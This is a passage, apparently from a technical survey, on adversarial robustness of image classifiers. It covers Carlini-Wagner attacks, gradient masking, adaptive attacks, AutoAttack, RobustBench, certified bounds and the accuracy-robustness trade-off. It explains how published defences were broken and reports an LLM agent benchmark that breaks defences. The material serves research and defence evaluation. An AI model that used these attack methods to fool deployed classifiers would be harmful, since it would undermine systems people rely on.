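The softer labels were meant to prevent overfitting and so remove the network's blind spots. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found a different reason for the good results. During training the network divides its scores by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. At T = 1 the network no longer divides the scores, so they stay huge.

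Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 5. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.7%. With a lead of 500, its probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The input gradient rounds to zero as well, so an attacker who follows it goes nowhere. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which score is highest, and the adversarial examples are still there. Carlini and Wagner could revive the 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues simply by dividing the scores by T before computing the loss. (The same correction did not revive FGSM, and they couldn't explain why.)

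### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Carlini and Wagner also designed an attack that avoids probabilities altogether. For a target class t, it looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ ),

where Z stands for the scores before their conversion into probabilities. The difference inside the brackets is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. It is positive as long as the attack is failing and negative once it has succeeded. The constant κ sets how clearly the target must win. At κ = 0 a bare win is enough, and from then on the search only tries to shrink δ. The weight c plays the same part as in the 2013 attack, and the attacker again finds it by repeated halving of a range.

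They compared seven penalties for the second term. The cross-entropy loss, which most earlier attacks used, did badly even on an ordinary MNIST network, where it needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the difference in scores. They traced this to the size of the gradient, which grew from about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image to about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight on the penalty large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the adversarial example.

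The attack succeeded on every image for distilled networks, under each of the three norms tested. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But a perturbation of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than three brightness steps.

### Gradient masking

Distillation had made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models that the designers had chosen.

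| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced the jumps with smooth ramps to compute the gradient. This gradient is approximate, but following it for many steps leads to adversarial examples. When a defence tries to clean the image before classifying it, the attacker can compute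 the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing, because the cleaned image should look much like the original.

The random resizing defence enlarges each image by a small random amount and pads it with zeros at random, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. An attacker can still find a usable direction by averaging the gradient over a sample of draws. This avoids having to attack the full range of draws, which the defence's designers had called "computationally impossible".

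PixelDefend belongs to a third group of defences, which run a long chain of computations before classifying the input. Gradients passed back through such a chain tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. Attackers could again get around this by replacing the chain with a simpler approximation when computing gradients.

A defence can mask gradients without its designers noticing, so Athalye and colleagues list signs that should make them suspicious:

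- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some images survive even an unlimited budget, under which the attacker could replace the image altogether.

None of these can happen if the attacks are working properly. The designers' own results for thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign. Their direct attack left the network with 80% accuracy, but images made to fool a different network reduced it to 67%.

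### Why adversarial training held

The two defences that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One had a claimed accuracy of only 16% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.015, which the attack reduced to 15%. The other, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% at ε = 0.031. They had already attacked it with many steps and checked for all the warning signs, so there was little left for outsiders to find.

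PGD training also makes masking harder. A network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by misleading the attack. Misleading a single-step attack is easy, and networks trained on FGSM images learn to do it. Misleading a search that starts at a random point and recomputes the gradient at every step is apparently harder than becoming somewhat robust. Thermometer encoding supports this explanation. Its designers combined it with adversarial training but used a weak attack for the inner maximisation, and the combined defence reached only 30% accuracy, well below PGD training alone.

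Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training on ℓ∞ perturbations gave only limited protection against perturbations measured in other norms.

### Attacks made for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, using everything the threat model lets an attacker know about it. Hardly any defence papers tested against such attacks in 2017. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), about a third did so in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper also examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. Its attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen and showed that most added no robustness.

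They needed no new techniques for this. Designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own. Others had built an attack as complicated as the defence, with many terms in its objective, when only one or two parts of the defence mattered. In several cases the attacker's loss was inconsistent, meaning that a higher loss did not reliably bring the attacker closer to a wrong label, so even a perfect search for its maximum could miss an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues' comparison of two outputs, described earlier, shows the same flaw in the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

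One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero, so a slight change to the image changes which values are kept and makes the output jump. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of one such network to 0.16%, even though the network had also been adversarially trained.

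Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Defences have kept failing in familiar ways. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a network that processes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate layers. It did very well under standard attacks, and perturbations aimed at a class even resembled that class, which many people took as a sign of real robustness. A team including Carlini and Tramèr then showed that the noise and the way of combining predictions masked the gradients, and that standard adaptive techniques removed most of the measured robustness.

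Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to remove perturbations before classification, had a similar history. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an overview of the field, reports that Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests computed gradients through the generator incorrectly and tried too few of its random draws. When they corrected both errors, the defence's robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote over several purified copies.

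### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and researchers have little incentive to break their own defences. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without adjusting it. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

The first two attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, far longer than usual, to explore the whole ball. At fixed checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps have raised the loss, and go back to the best point found so far. One of them maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other maximises a quantity that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, whose untargeted form is

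−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the correct class in the lead, it equals −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a network can't hide behind large scores as the distilled ones did. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

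The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, judging only by the network's output scores. The table shows why Croce and Hein combined such different methods. It gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

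| Attack | Network of Pang and colleagues | k-Winners-Take-All | Network of Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 89.48% | 39.99% | 44.75% |
| PGD, scale-free loss | 0.00% | 32.34% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% | 53.10% |
| All four together | 0.00% | 18.50% | 44.04% |
| Designers' own figure | 31.4% | 52.4% | 47.04% |

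The first network looks almost invulnerable to the cross-entropy attack, but two other attacks fool it on every image. FAB finds no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.28%. Random search does well against this defence because it doesn't need the gradients that the defence destroys. For the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point, as expected if its gradients are reliable.

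Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It measured lower robust accuracy than the network's original paper in all but one case, where its figure was 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight.

### How much the 2017 result changed

The network of Mądry and colleagues has probably withstood more attacks than any other. In July 2017 the group published *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which invited anyone to attack a CIFAR-10 network trained with their method. They kept the network's weights secret at first, and the best of their own initial attacks, made on a separately trained copy, reduced its accuracy to 63.39%. After they released the weights in December, 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 47.04%, so secrecy had made the network look 16 points more robust.

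In August 2018 the same attack with ten random restarts lowered accuracy to 45.21%, and a new method lowered it to 44.71%. AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04% in 2020, which RobustBench still lists as the lowest known figure. Years of stronger attacks have therefore reduced the defence's measured accuracy by three percentage points. This is weaker evidence than a proof, since an unknown attack could still do much better, but other defences of the same period lost 30 points or more in a single re-examination.

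### RobustBench as a protocol

A leaderboard is only fair if the same test works equally well on every entry. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict which networks can enter RobustBench. A network's gradients must generally be non-zero, which excludes encodings that round the input. It must give the same output each time it sees the same image, which excludes randomised defences. It also must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because attackers would struggle to compute gradients through one. Croce and colleagues admit that these rules could exclude a good defence, and say they would lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test appeared.

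Designers also have to publish a paper and give the maintainers the trained network, though they don't have to make the network public. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. The software also checks for one of the warning signs from 2018, and raises a flag if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached. The maintainers added this flag because of their experience with k-Winners-Take-All, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran the random search from 30 starting points instead of one.

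Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed network, and the leaderboard ranks each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. Several corrections concern components that designers had added to an already robust network.

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
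| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases AutoAttack showed an improvement, but under a better-suited attack the modified network was less robust than the original. For the neural ODE block, adding perturbations computed on the original network was enough to show this. So a gain of a few points under AutoAttack is poor evidence that a new component improves robustness, even when the entry follows all the rules. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that corrects for objectives in which the gradient of one term dominates that of another. This attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

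### More than one budget

The leaderboard reports accuracy at a single ε, but a network that outperforms another at 8/255 may do worse than it at 12/255. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) proposed measuring the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Biggio and Roli, who worked on the 2013 malware research, are among the co-authors.

They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful perturbation, as Szegedy's and Carlini and Wagner's did. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if the smallest perturbations found for four images measure 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.015, 50% at 0.03 and 0% at 0.05. For each image they keep the smallest perturbation found by any attack in a large pool, and they call the resulting curve of robust accuracy against budget the attack frontier.

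Running every attack in the pool takes a lot of computation. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, and build an ensemble step by step, adding the attack that gains the most per query. They tested the ensembles on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that they hadn't used in building them. Under ℓ2, an ensemble with 4,000 queries per image came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries per image. Under ℓ∞, their ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13.

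The defences' rankings depended heavily on the budget ε. When the researchers moved ε away from the RobustBench value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences shifted by at least two places under ℓ∞. They propose ranking each defence by the gap between its curve and the best curve of any tested network, summed over all budgets.

The frontier is built from the results of attacks, so every point on it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. It shows how far one attack falls short of the best in the pool. If every attack in the pool misses certain adversarial examples, as all the earlier attacks did with defensive distillation, the frontier misses them too.

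### AI agents as testers

If adaptive attacks need a specialist for each defence, an AI system that could do the specialist's work would remove the bottleneck. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave a language model agent the code of defences against adversarial examples and measured how many it could break without help. Some of the defences are written as exercises, like those in a course, and the others are code that researchers published.

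The agent they designed broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences. A stronger model broke fewer exercises, 54%, but more of the real defences, 21%. Success on tidy exercises therefore predicted little about success on real code. These scores date from March 2025, and the models available at the end of 2026 are much better at programming, so the scores are only a baseline and don't show what agents can do now. Even in 2025, one model could break about a fifth of the benchmark's published defences by itself, a task that Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 was impossible to automate.

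### Bounds passed from layer to layer

However good the tester, an attack that fails proves nothing. To get a ceiling on the loss, one has to account for every image in the ball at once, and the simplest way is to track intervals. Before the first layer, each pixel value lies within ε of its original. If the inputs to a unit lie within distances rᵢ of central values cᵢ, then its weighted sum lies within

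|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … 

of the sum computed from the central values. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of the interval with zero. The computer repeats this layer by layer. If, at the end, the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation in the ball can change the label.

For a linear classifier, this gives the exact width from the 2014 argument, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With more layers the intervals become too wide, because each one ignores how the units depend on each other. The layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound was too large for the same reason in the network that computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If x ranges from −1 to 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval for the sum runs from 0 to 2, although the sum never exceeds 1.

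In 2017 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published a tighter method, based on a convex relaxation. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The unit's true graph is a bent line, flat up to zero and then rising. They replace it with the triangle of points that satisfy

output ≥ 0, output ≥ z and output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains the bent line, so any bound that holds for the triangle also holds for the network. For the |x| network, l = −1 and u = 1. The triangle's upper edge limits one unit to (x + 1)/2 and the other to (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so the relaxation gives the true maximum, whereas the intervals gave 2. In larger networks, the relaxation's bound is usually somewhat above the true maximum.

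With every unit relaxed in this way, finding the smallest lead of the correct class over another is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly, but doing so for every image would be slow. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual problem, in which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid bound on the lead. They get a good solution from a single backward pass through a network that closely resembles the original.

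### Training on the bound

Networks trained in the usual way are hard to certify with any of these methods, because the slack builds up over the layers. Wong and Kolter therefore trained on the bound. Their method computes the largest lead over the correct class that the relaxation allows each wrong class, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss calculated from those leads. Unlike the loss in PGD training, this relaxed loss is never below the true maximum, so no allowed perturbation can cause a higher loss. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, they trained a network with a proved error rate below 5.8%.

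Training also changes the network so that the bounds fit it better. The triangle adds slack only where a unit's input can be either positive or negative. For inputs between l and u, its greatest height above the bent line is −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 for an interval from −1 to 1 but only 0.095 for one from −0.1 to 1.9. Training can therefore reduce the certified loss by keeping units on or off throughout the ball. This is why training has worked even with plain intervals, which are the loosest bounds but take little more computation than running the network twice. The MNIST network with the 93.32% certificate came from a method that combines intervals with a tighter relaxation.

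The restriction limits what the network can represent, because a network whose units can't switch within the ball is close to linear there. This matters little for MNIST digits but a great deal for photographs.

### Randomised smoothing

Computing bounds layer by layer requires access to the network's internals, and the bounds weaken as the network grows. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how large a perturbation its guarantee covers.

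Take any classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value of the image, many times over. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f chooses most often. If f chooses that class with probability p, and p is more than one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32.

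The proof rests on how much two clouds of noise overlap. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud, but most of the noisy images that could have come from the old cloud could also have come from the new one. The attacker does best if f happens to give the top class on one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to δ, and another class on the far side. In that worst case, the probability of the top class after the shift is

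Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

At σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.25 reduces the class's probability from p = 90% to about 61%, and one of length 0.32 reduces it to 50%, where the class can lose its majority. Since a classifier this vulnerable could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

The exact value of p is not known either, so the computer estimates it by sampling, and the certificate holds only with high confidence. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. This is the largest radius that this number of samples can certify at that confidence, however robust the classifier is. A larger σ extends the radius, but the noise then obscures more of the image. Even at σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 13.9, over 40 times the radius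 of 0.32, and f has to be trained on noisy images to classify them well.

The method works for networks of any size, but its guarantees are naturally in the ℓ2 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 1.5 brightness steps per value. Covering the usual budget of eight steps would require a radius of 1.74, but 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

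### The gap between certificates and attacks

RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 includes one network that it describes as verifiably robust, from a 2020 conference paper. At ε = 8/255, these are its figures next to those of the top entry:

| | Unaltered images | Correct under attack | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified network, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Top entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed |

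The best attack-tested accuracy is more than 41 points above the verified network's certified accuracy. RobustBench ranks entries by attacks and doesn't collect certificates, so other networks may have better proofs than this one. The verified network's accuracy under attack is only 0.4 points above its certified accuracy, or 40 images in 10,000, so better attacks or tighter proofs could hardly change either figure. Both are low mainly because training for the bound left the network classifying fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly. The top RobustBench entry is far more accurate, but its robust accuracy is supported only by the failure of known attacks.

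Croce and colleagues point out that certified bounds are often much too pessimistic unless they were part of the training, so certifying a network after ordinary adversarial training doesn't close the gap. A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that computed it. Talluri reports that SoundnessBench, a benchmark built by He and colleagues, exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

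## The cost in ordinary accuracy, from 2018

PGD training made Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks less accurate on unaltered images, although adversarial training had slightly improved accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits in 2014 and 2015. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured how this drop in accuracy grows with the perturbation budget in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each version at its training budget.

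| Training budget | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | not applicable |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Using ordinary images for half of each batch at 8/255 recovered five points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by four. With few training images, adversarial training worked like extra data and improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually reduced clean accuracy.

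Ordinarily trained networks show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. By its fitted formula, the ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. A network that can tell dog breeds apart has to respond to small details, which an attacker can alter.

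### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off is unavoidable in an artificial problem. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches y only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations the wrong way, which happens 0.13% of the time.

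An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This changes their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of at most 0.06 can't flip its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak features' average | 99.87% | 0.13% |
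| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Minimising the worst-case loss leads to the second classifier. In a linear classifier, a positive weight w on a weak feature raises the correct class's score by 0.03w on average, but lets the attacker lower it by 0.06w. Adversarial training therefore reduces the weight to zero, and the classifier loses the information that made it almost perfect on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar effect in linear classifiers trained to distinguish 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only those above a certain correlation.

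A cleverer classifier can't have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy in this problem. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature points to one class and the weak features come from the other, and the weak features are right. After the attack, this conflict occurs in 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. The two sorts of conflict look identical, so the classifier has to treat them alike. Let s be the share of conflicts in which it sides with the strong feature, and r the share of the remaining inputs in which it contradicts both kinds of feature. Then:

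- clean error = 0.05s + 0.95r
- accuracy under this attack = 0.95s + 0.05r

Robust accuracy is never more than 19 times the clean error rate. For any p of at least one half, the factor is p/(1 − p), which is 19 when p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves. More data can't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

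### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the errors into two groups:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so an allowed perturbation can change the label. Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network had a natural error of 12.7% and an estimated boundary error of 41.5%, based on a 20-step PGD attack.

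Reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the class alternates every ε. A classifier that follows these stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error.

Their training method, TRADES, puts a weight β on robustness. In the form that *SORA* gives, it solves

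min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ],

where f now gives class probabilities. The KL divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ Pₖ ln(Pₖ/Qₖ), measures how far the probabilities Q are from P, and is zero when they are equal. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right, and so pushes the boundary away from the images. PGD training has only one term, the loss on the altered image.

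For example, suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the unaltered image and 60% on the worst altered one. Its ordinary loss is 0.11 and its divergence is 0.23. A network that always gives both classes 50% has an ordinary loss of 0.69 and no divergence. At β = 1 the first network has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.69. At β = 6 its total rises to 1.46, so the network that always gives 50% has the lower total.

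The search for δ uses PGD, starting from a slightly noisy copy of the image. It can't start from the image itself because the divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too.

Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031.

| β | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
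| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight β increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 gains only half a point. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

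Trained with TRADES at β = 1, a larger network reached 88.64% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.14% under PGD. At β = 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. With ordinary training, it reached 95.29% on unaltered images. The published network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.30% on unaltered images and 47.04% under the same attack, so TRADES at β = 1 did better on both measures. At least some of the accuracy lost in 2017 was therefore due to the training method.

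### Classes that lie far apart

In both artificial examples, an attacker can turn inputs of one class into ordinary inputs of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible in real datasets. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as dogs and birds.

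| Dataset | Twice the budget ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Each altered image lies within ε of the original, so two images can share an altered version only if they are within 2ε of each other. Images of different classes in these datasets are farther apart than that, so they share no altered versions. The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

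Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations of size ε. Their classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest image of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and more than 2ε from the others. After a perturbation of size ε, it is at most ε from its own class and still more than ε from the others, so the label stays the same. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification and comes from current training methods.

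### Whether the two results conflict

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' problem are not separated. The weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, so any combination of their values can occur in either class.

The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because a sample from that problem would also look separated. In a sample of 60,000, it is practically certain that every pair of examples from different classes differs by more than 3 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. Twice the budget is only 0.12, so the sample would easily pass the test, although no classifier for the problem can be both highly accurate and robust. Finding no close pairs in a dataset therefore can't show that the trade-off is avoidable for new images. Yang and colleagues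 acknowledge that their measurements cover only the datasets, not every image that could occur.

Human vision is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues, since people supply the labels and small perturbations don't affect their judgments. But the paper warns that a robust classifier may exist without being learnable from data. It describes a family of problems where a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but the robust one is not necessarily learnable. The classifier in the separation theorem has a similar difficulty, because it needs to know every image in each class. If it has only the training images, the one nearest to a new image may belong to the wrong class.

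Tsipras and colleagues add that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. A network that gave up these patterns would lose accuracy even if a perfect classifier existed. Experiments from 2019 looked for such patterns in real images.

Yang and colleagues' training results show that the accuracy is lost in generalising to new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered training images and about 93% of them under a ten-step PGD attack, but on test images it scored only 83.51% and 43.51%. Adding dropout to TRADES at β = 6 raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.69%, still nine points below ordinary training. On SVHN, dropout raised both accuracies for every robust method they tested.

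This supports their view that training could improve, but it doesn't settle whether better training would remove the trade-off. A large enough network could also memorise a sample from the artificial problem, with a wide margin around each example, and still do badly on new examples.

### What counts as robust

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace part of the trade-off to the worst-case loss. If 90% of people would call an image a cat, but only 60% would do so after a small change within the budget, an ideal model would give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. But the usual worst-case loss compares the output on the altered image with the label probabilities of the original, so the ideal model has a divergence of 0.23. A model that answers 0.9 both times has a divergence of zero, although its answer for the altered image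 is wrong. Training with this loss therefore favours predictions that change too little.

An alternative measure, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's output on each altered image with the true probabilities for that altered image. A model that outputs these true probabilities then has zero error, so perfect accuracy no longer conflicts with perfect robustness.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for every altered image, so the trainer can't compute SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues show that if the loss is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, then

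SCORE ≤ usual worst-case loss + C,

where C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the ball and doesn't depend on the model. Lowering the usual loss therefore lowers a ceiling on SCORE. KL divergence isn't such a distance, and plain distances trained poorly, so they used squared error, for which a similar bound holds. They also show that SCORE has to rise again once the usual loss, measured as a distance, falls far enough below C, which may help to explain robust overfitting.

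Replacing KL divergence with squared error in TRADES and capping the loss raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 49.14% to 49.57%. In a larger network also trained on generated images, β could be reduced from 6 to 3 without loss of robustness, and clean accuracy rose from 86.64% to 88.60%.

These gains are far smaller than the whole gap, and Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when training data are limited. They also keep the usual test, because they assume that the most likely label is the same throughout the ε-ball. That assumption fails in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where an attacked input usually has features that almost always belong to the other class in unaltered inputs. If the correct answer were the most likely class of the altered input, the most accurate classifier would also be perfectly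 robust. The trade-off in that problem therefore depends on keeping the original label as the correct answer.

Other definitions of robustness are too easy to satisfy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that if robustness means only that nearby inputs get the same label, a classifier that always predicts one class is perfectly robust. The paper also requires the labels to be correct, and argues that overlap between classes then limits the robust accuracy that anyone can certify.

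### How large the gap is now

Papers on robust networks rarely report what the same network would score after ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected these figures for 186 robust models on RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how many percentage points lower their clean accuracy is, on average, than that of ordinary models. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

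| Setting | Robust models | Below the same or a similar architecture | Below the same architecture only | Below the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
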